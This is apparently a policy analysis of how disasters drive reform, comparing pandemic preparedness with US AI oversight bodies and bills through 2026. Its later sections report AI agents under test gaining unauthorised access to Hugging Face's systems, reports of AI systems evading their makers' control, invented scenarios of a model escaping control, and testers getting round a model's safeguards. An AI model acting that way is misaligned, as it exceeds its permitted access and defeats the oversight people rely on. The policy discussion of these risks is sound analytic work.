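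The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, reported in 2021 that departments had no detailed plans for some of the largest decisions of 2020, including how to protect people at high medical risk in their homes, support the wages of workers who couldn't work, and teach children while schools were closed. The Treasury took only weeks to design a programme that paid the wages of millions of people. The programme worked fairly well, though it also paid billions of pounds to people who weren't entitled to the money. This is some evidence that a capable department can improvise when it has money and staff.

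Improvising was slower when it depended on laboratories. The United States relied on CDC to design its first COVID-19 test, and when that test failed in February 2020, the country had no contracts in place to pay commercial laboratories to develop others. CDC signed such contracts with five companies in 2024. The contracts cost little until CDC asks for a test, but they must be renewed.

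## When a disaster leads to lasting institutions

CDC signed those testing contracts because its own test had failed in 2020. Many preparedness advocates hope for the same kind of learning on a larger scale, and expect a bad enough disaster to bring the reforms that warnings did not. Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Disasters sometimes lead to lasting reform, but their death tolls are a poor predictor of which ones will.

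### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and political will usually develop separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints about existing programmes or sudden events. Specialists draft proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Major reform becomes possible when all three coincide, and the opportunity rarely lasts long. *Policy entrepreneurs* are people who watch for such moments and push a favoured proposal.

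A disaster draws attention to a problem, but it doesn't supply a workable proposal or the political support to pass one. If nobody has a workable proposal, legislators may just give existing agencies more money. If the politics are hostile, they may do nothing, as often happens after school shootings.

In 1997 Thomas Birkland made the idea of a focusing event precise enough to measure. Birkland defined a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether one will hold attention.

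COVID-19 fits this definition badly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, points out that the disease took weeks to reach the United States, that it struck the whole world, and that American health officials knew about it before most of the public did. COVID-19 still dominated politics. Congress passed eleven laws about it between March and August 2020, the first of them two days after its introduction. But these laws paid for tests, wages and loans, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the emergency, so they couldn't rule out later reform.

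They also counted how often members of Congress mentioned new diseases between 1995 and 2020. By their estimate, mentions rose by about 70 percent for every 1.7 million additional COVID-19 cases worldwide. For bird flu, eight additional human cases were associated with a 32 percent rise. Congress was evidently reacting to what bird flu might become, so a small event can attract a lot of attention if people see it as a sign of something worse.

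### Whether worse disasters bring more reform

If disasters force governments to reform, countries hit by unusually bad ones should improve their policies more than others. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested this in 85 countries whose governments had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. For each country, the researchers compared the floods, storms and other hazards of 2007 to 2011 with the long-run average, then tracked how its scores changed in the following years.

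About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. Countries that had worse disasters than usual reported no more progress than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than their own averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed.

The scores may miss real improvements, because a disaster may make officials more honest about their failings and some reforms take longer than four years. The study also leaves out pandemics. It is still better evidence than a list of famous cases, because people remember the disasters that changed something.

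The famous cases don't show a link with severity either:

| Event | Immediate harm | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; fallout across Europe | Two binding treaties on nuclear accidents | 5 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Severe pollution in Alaska | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | US bioterrorism act | 8 months |
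| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Mass evacuation | Non-binding international plan | 6 months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | More than a million American deaths | PREVENT Pandemics Act | Nearly 3 years |

Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, governments discovered that no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about the fallout, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft one. That treaty was in place when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, so there was less left to fix.

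### After the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters closely match Birkland's definition. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The attack also kept Senate staff out of one of their office buildings for three months.

A proposal was also ready, because in 2000 Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy had persuaded Congress to authorise programmes for public health emergencies, though Congress had provided little of the money for them. In June 2002, before BioShield and PAHPA, Congress passed a much larger act with almost no opposition. It gave the national stockpile a firm legal basis, tightened controls on laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, and authorised grants to states and hospitals.

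Nobody can say how much of this was due to the anthrax letters, because the first ones were posted a week after the September 11 attacks. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, was more a response to the attacks. Most of these institutions still exist, though their budgets have shrunk.

Enthusiasm for other measures faded quickly. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered. No attack came, and reports of heart inflammation among the vaccinated discouraged others.

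### After COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 times as many Americans as the anthrax letters, but Congress could not agree to set up a national commission to investigate it. *Proposals for a COVID-19 Congressional Advisory Commission in the 117th Congress* (Straus, 2021) compares six bills to create one, three in each chamber. Senators Murray and Burr included a version in their PREVENT Pandemics Act, but negotiators removed it in December 2022 (Axios, 2022). An opinion article in The Hill, *In lieu of a COVID Commission, a new report exposes CDC failures*, noted that neither President Biden nor Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had shown enthusiasm for the idea.

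Each party had something to fear from a COVID-19 inquiry, since it would have covered both Trump's decisions and Biden's. But that doesn't fully explain why the inquiry never happened, because the 9/11 Commission also examined two administrations. Congress created that commission despite White House reluctance because victims' families kept up the pressure. Its report appeared in July 2004, and by December Congress had reorganised the intelligence agencies. The families of people who died of COVID-19 never had comparable influence.

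The surviving parts of the PREVENT Pandemics Act were still the first broad reform of preparedness law since the pandemic began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (2023). Besides creating OPPR, the act required the Senate to confirm future CDC directors, which gives Congress more control over the agency but probably also makes a vacancy harder to fill. In *The Public Health Fixes That Missed the Omnibus*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, and several colleagues thought that the spending law that included the act dealt only narrowly with some of the main influences on preparedness.

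States made larger changes, mostly in the opposite direction. In March 2021 Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel public health orders. Two months later Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless legislators extend it. These are lasting institutional reforms that followed a disaster, but not the ones preparedness specialists wanted.

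### The critics' case

Critics of lockdowns and mandates think the states were correcting the right mistake. They think governments did too much harm with the powers they had, and that more preparedness money would reward the agencies responsible. *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, blames the CDC's advice for unnecessary deaths, economic damage and "severe and possibly permanent education losses". It complains that Congress responded by raising the agency's budget by $760 million. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, was milder. It argued that some states balanced health against social and economic life well and others did not, and that Congress should hold the agencies to account.

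The critics' case is strongest on schools. American pupils lost more learning where classrooms stayed closed for longer, and many European countries reopened primary schools within months. Sweden kept most of its primary schools open throughout. It had more deaths per head than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but few excess deaths by European standards over the following years.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared nearby American businesses under different rules in spring 2020. Visits fell by about 60 percent overall, mostly because people chose to stay at home. Legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. This weakens the claim that lockdowns caused most of the economic damage, but it also suggests that the orders prevented fewer infections than their defenders assumed.

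Limits on emergency powers are also risky, because a legislature that can cancel a bad school closure can also cancel a justified quarantine. The next virus may be much more dangerous to children. Reformers could have asked for both tighter limits on long closures and better laboratories, but few on either side did.

In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having* (2026), the center's director, Michael Osterholm, criticizes a Senate hearing with Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIAID, as futile because senators repeated old arguments and hardly asked how to prepare for the next pandemic. He still wants a body like the 9/11 Commission to examine which decisions worked, how officials should use emergency powers and which investments were worthwhile, without first having to settle where the virus came from. He praises the CDC for publishing a candid review of its own failures.

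Osterholm has long campaigned for more preparedness and is not a neutral judge of the critics. For example, he defends school closures by pointing to more than 1,500 child deaths, but says that most of them came in 2021 and 2022. Those later deaths can't explain why schools closed in March 2020. A commission could have examined this kind of dispute in detail.

### The World Health Organization and the pandemic agreement

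The pandemic also led the largest funder of the World Health Organization (WHO) to withdraw. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The same order took the United States out of talks on a new pandemic treaty.

The other countries finished most of that treaty without it. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It doesn't bind anyone yet, because countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex covering pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

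Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would provide some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. The main agreement sets a target of 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and missed their original deadline of May 2026. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African countries want access and benefits to carry equal weight. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a company would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Some participants argue that companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only if they can see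 what they get back. That is a reasonable concern, because South Africa faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant.

In September 2026, delegates negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Several saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The latest round ended on 13 November without an agreed text. Countries now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Even then, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

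### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House asked why some crises lead to international rules and others don't, with AI in mind. Its researchers read published accounts, interviewed experts and compared three crises, which they chose partly because governments had responded to them so differently. They identified four conditions that help reform to last:

- **Framing:** people see the event as a shared threat and not as an isolated failure.
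- **Authority:** someone whom others accept as legitimate can make decisions quickly.
- **Existing pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures are already in place.
- **Aligned incentives:** the main actors gain from keeping the reform after the crisis.

| | 2008 financial crisis | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Bank failures in every major economy | Random attack that hit hospitals | Disputed origin and distrust of experts |
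| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Britain's new cyber security centre | WHO had no power to enforce |
| Existing pathways | G20 and a forum of regulators | Good in Britain, few between countries | Present but weak |
| Incentives | All major economies suffered together | Firms and officials both wanted it stopped | Countries competed for vaccines |
| Result | New bank rules in many countries | British reforms, little international change | Little lasting international change |

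WannaCry was malicious software that locked users out of their files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher working independently found a way to stop it. Chatham House concludes that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones, because politicians leave more of the work to specialists.

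The four conditions are plausible and fit well with Kingdon's and Birkland's work, but three cases can't establish them. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and the study covers at most three of those combinations. The financial crisis met all four conditions and COVID-19 met almost none, so any one of the conditions could explain the difference. Something else could also explain it, such as regulators being able to write rules for banks but not for viruses.

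The researchers also knew how each crisis had ended when they judged whether it met the conditions. WHO had existed since 1948 and had binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which would have looked like an existing pathway if the response had gone well. The list of conditions also changes by the end of the chapter, where "symmetric harm" and "epistemic clarity" (agreement about what happened) have replaced incentives and framing.

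Institutions that last can also be weakened. In 2018 Congress relaxed the post-crisis rules for American banks with less than $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 did, because it was sudden, involved two identifiable companies and suggested that worse could happen.

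Politicians reacted fast. On 23 July, House members presented a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same day, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier AI developers. Its sponsors could move quickly because they took it from a broader bill they already had (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). This is a good example of Kingdon's ready proposal. In August, a Democratic lawmaker sought to add rules on containing models to the act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

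In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate in opening an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Legislation moved more slowly, and by 17 September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

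Chatham House's conditions help to explain why the results fell short of the attention. There was only partial agreement on how to frame the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which Hawley treated it as a question of liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots" and wanted independent testing throughout development. A liability law would mostly apply after the damage, while testing might prevent some of it.

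The government's authority was weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to testify, and the power to shut down a dangerous model was still a proposal. A legal advocacy group turned to the courts and existing law, suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing laws might cover such cases but that new ones would be clearer.

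Incentives may be the largest obstacle. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. His point is fair for agents that act without permission, but it doesn't show that China would accept limits on its models' capabilities.

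Less dramatic incidents get much less attention. Another witness said an AI system had helped someone attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents involving AI agents.

In November, members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). This was less than five months after the incident, and Congress took eight months to pass the bioterrorism act after the anthrax letters. But like the PAHPA renewal, any AI bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again in a new Congress.

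## US institutions for AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The new caucus in Congress can build on the Commerce Department's small centre for testing frontier AI. The centre has survived a change of president, but it has struggled to keep a leader and no longer publishes its results.

### A centre without a law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidelines for testing AI models. It also required companies to tell the department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then in use. Two days later, the department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST that the order itself had not established.

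This was a quick way to start, but no law required the institute to exist, to employ anyone or to report its findings. Companies also chose whether to take part in its testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff could then measure, for example, how well a model found weaknesses in software and tell the company the results, but they could not delay a release.

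President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report. The institute survived because it didn't depend on the order and Congress had already funded it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

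In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the new name as a real shift from safety towards standards and innovation. The tests changed less than the name, since CAISI still looked for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, though it paid more attention to Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

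### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The limit was the same in 2024. Britain gives its counterpart about eight times as much, as the Associated Press reported on 8 November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

BARDA had about a hundred times the centre's budget in 2026, but it funds clinical trials and buys products, while the centre mostly needs skilled staff and computing power, so the companies the centre tests are a better comparison. One bill before Congress defines a "very large" developer partly as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company that just met that threshold would have spent, on average, more than 300 times the centre's annual budget each year.

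Ten million dollars may be enough, because testing a model costs far less than training one and companies do much of the testing themselves. Nobody in Congress, including the centre's main supporters, seems to know the right figure.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Accounts of what happened next differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

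The *Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, but its account fits a later report that the White House was becoming involved in the centre at around that time. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, whose source was a Commerce official.

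Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department gave no reason. Quartz (2026) reported that the department made Arvind Raman acting director and said it would announce a permanent one in the coming weeks. Raman had been running NIST for only seven weeks, and kept that job too. More than three months later, the centre still had no permanent head.

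The vacancy came at a bad time, because Congress was just beginning to respond to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In November the White House also fired Cairncross, one of the two officials overseeing the centre, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Any administration would find this job hard to fill, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for one of the few companies that build them. Hiring them creates a conflict of interest, but excluding them leaves few candidates. A government could reasonably bar recent employees of all these companies, but objecting only to those from a company that is quarrelling with the president doesn't solve the problem.

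### The June order and the end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The process has three parts:

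1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen their defences, and may include operators of critical infrastructure.

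Every part of the order is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise licensing or compulsory approval of new models. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testers, only has to be consulted. The testing process covers only cyberattacks, so the order creates no equivalent for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports helped other researchers and had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Budd, 2026). The centre had published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek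 model on 1 May, but it was still not publishing in November.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than NIST does. But the public can't learn much from tests it never sees. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. The AI centre could publish a model's overall results and keep the dangerous details secret.

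Secrecy also makes the centre's budget harder to defend. Legislators can ask for classified briefings, but voters can't check whether the tests are finding anything, which is the problem in Gailmard and Patty's model.

### The voluntary pact and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By 8 November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. Biden had also relied on voluntary promises, but under his arrangement companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute and follow the government's testing guidelines.

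Around the same time, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change went well beyond the centre. NIST's general web page on AI, first published in 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*. The second renaming is therefore much weaker evidence about the centre's purpose than the first.

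On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and to deal with industry and public groups. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. The White House says Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on the technology's risks.

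The US now has a coordinating role for AI policy similar to the one Congress designed for pandemics in 2022. But Clayton has to do this work while overseeing the country's intelligence agencies. Raman and OPPR's Sara Brenner similarly had to combine coordination with other duties.

### Independence or influence

In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

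Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts run such institutions. Others think working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both outcomes are possible, and the centre's recent history gives the critics some support. It stopped publishing reports after White House officials began helping to run it, and by November it had no new director and no announced increase in funding. But Reuters reports that CAISSI has a role in the administration's system for testing models before release, so it may be doing more useful work than before, in secret.

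Some people who wanted a pandemic office inside the White House may be uneasy about moving AI testers there, and the two positions are consistent. A coordinator has to settle disputes between departments, so the main reason to put one in the White House is access to the president. A tester sometimes has to report that a product the president has praised is dangerous, which is easier from outside the White House. The usual solution is to give testing to an independent laboratory and coordination to a White House official who reads its reports.

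### Putting the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed one amendment to authorise $100 million, which Congress would still have had to appropriate, and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but didn't want the issue to hold up the bill.

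The same measure was part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. That draft would have the commerce secretary choose the centre's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre could then be emptied as OPPR was, unless Congress added a minimum staff size and a deadline for replacing the director. Like the summer's other AI bills, the committee's bill was still waiting for a House vote in mid-September.

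### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues, would give the Commerce Department real power over AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places heavier duties on larger developers:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
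| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the department |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Companies that break these rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

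The rules concern *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The casualty threshold is much lower than the 10 million deaths that pandemic modellers often use.

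Verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A similar calculation supports spare vaccine factories, but epidemic researchers had centuries of data on the severity of outbreaks. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and nobody would have the data to settle the disagreement.

The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict work on a model, its release or its use inside the company. It would work as follows:

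1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. After a fuller written finding, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it.
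4. The company can then challenge the order in court. Before that, it can bring only constitutional claims.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill gives most of the other work to a new under secretary for AI security and doesn't mention the testing centre. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for companies and verifiers, which looks optimistic given how badly the White House missed its deadline for the gain-of-function policy.

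A vacancy could do more damage here than it did at OPPR. The largest companies would have to hire a verifier only after the under secretary had licensed one, so that duty might never begin if the post stayed empty. But the duties to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit begin a year after the bill becomes law, even if the post is empty. The bill provides no money except fees to cover the cost of the company register.

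Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill an improvement on the June draft but wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill that month as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

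Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress.

Going to court first would be slower in an emergency. It would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, a reasonable concern after what happened to Burns. Allowing a court to review an order within days of its taking effect would largely address both problems.

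### California and New York

While Congress debated these bills, states passed laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

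OpenAI has proposed turning these laws and Illinois's SB 315 into a national standard and then stopping states from setting their own. It calls this "reverse federalism" and wants a stronger federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The FRONTIER Act would similarly bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. It sets no end date, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

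A single national rule makes sense for AI products because companies release them everywhere at once, whereas pandemic programmes need laboratories and nurses in every state. But state AI laws also provide a backup, since California can keep collecting incident reports when a federal office has no director.

The timing in the FRONTIER Act could weaken that insurance. The bill's limit on state laws has no delayed start date, while its federal duties to publish frameworks and commission audits begin up to a year later. If courts applied the limit to laws already in force, companies might spend months under neither set of rules. Congress could avoid this by leaving state laws in place until the federal system is working. The bill would let state attorneys general receive some company reports and sue over violations, but the procedure for signing up depends on the under secretary's regulations.

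### The pandemic office and the AI centre compared

| | OPPR | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law of 2022, with no minimum number of staff | Commerce Department decision of 2023; bill to put it into law still pending |
| Money | No budget of its own; the first director put full costs at $6.8 million a year | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Leadership | No director from January 2025 to July 2026; the current one also became acting head of the FDA | Two directors left between April and July 2026; the head of NIST is also acting director |
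| Output | Outbreak playbook and help with milk testing; a report to Congress fell due while it had no staff | Public evaluations until May 2026; none since the White House intervened |

Congress set the same $10 million limit for the AI centre under Biden and Trump, and it gave OPPR no budget of its own under either. Both bodies probably get little money because neither sends funds to states or hospitals, so few legislators have anything to lose locally if one shrinks.

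The vacancies also share a cause: in both cases, one person can choose the head without a Senate vote and has no deadline for doing so. That doesn't explain every vacancy, though. Burns seems to have lost his job because of the administration's quarrel with a company, and another president might well have kept him.

The reason the reports stopped is harder to determine. This administration gave the order, but any president would have to consider what to publish as models get better at hacking. If a later president allowed publication again, when models were even more capable, that would suggest politics had mattered more than security.

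Pandemic offices have been reorganised after every change of party in the White House since 1998, while the AI centre has been through only one such change. Most of the trouble at both bodies also happened under the same president. Their similarities are therefore weak evidence that AI institutions will always be this unstable.

OPPR lost its entire staff despite having a basis in law, while the AI centre kept working without one. One likely reason is that the centre is useful to people with influence. AI companies wanted a single office to deal with, and the White House wanted models tested. OPPR mostly served other government agencies, which could carry on without it.

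## Plans for AI emergencies modelled on pandemic practice

In a 2024 article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Akash Wasil pointed out that a test can show officials that an AI model is dangerous without showing them how to respond. President Biden's executive order told departments to test models, but it didn't specify what would happen if a test found that a model could help someone develop a weapon of mass destruction. Wasil expected a rushed response. Researchers have since drawn on pandemic practice to propose response plans. Their proposals address several failures of the 2020 pandemic response, but offer much less on how to keep such arrangements funded and staffed.

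### Three imagined emergencies

Wasil and colleagues based their 2024 programme on three invented scenarios. In the first, a company uses a new model to automate its AI research. Progress speeds up about tenfold, staff stop understanding the experiments, and the model escapes human control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work, and runs it without adequate safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within a few months users find a cheap way around the safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

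For each scenario, they asked whether the federal government would notice in time, whether the warning would reach someone senior, and whether that person could act on it. They found gaps at every stage. Biden's order required companies to report the results of safety tests, but not a dangerous ability that an engineer noticed outside those tests. A junior official who received a tip might not know whom to call. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research could threaten national security.

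The three scenarios are stories rather than forecasts, and Wasil and colleagues consider their particular account of an AI takeover unlikely. They also accept that response plans can do little once a model's weights have been stolen or published, because nobody can recall the copies. They therefore recommend mostly prevention for two of the scenarios, such as much tighter security at AI companies.

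### Detecting an emergency

Disease surveillance depends on doctors and laboratories reporting unusual cases. The nearest equivalent for AI is the staff of the companies that build the models. Wasil and colleagues want a government agency to interview these staff regularly, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as the United States has at nuclear plants. Chatham House suggests that third parties also monitor how models behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch markets before examining a firm's books. Outsiders could do this without much help from a company, but only for models it has released.

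In one of the worst American failures of early 2020, a faulty test left officials unable to see where the virus was spreading. Better detection would address this kind of failure. For AI, the most developed part of detection is model testing, but it relies mainly on access that developers grant voluntarily.

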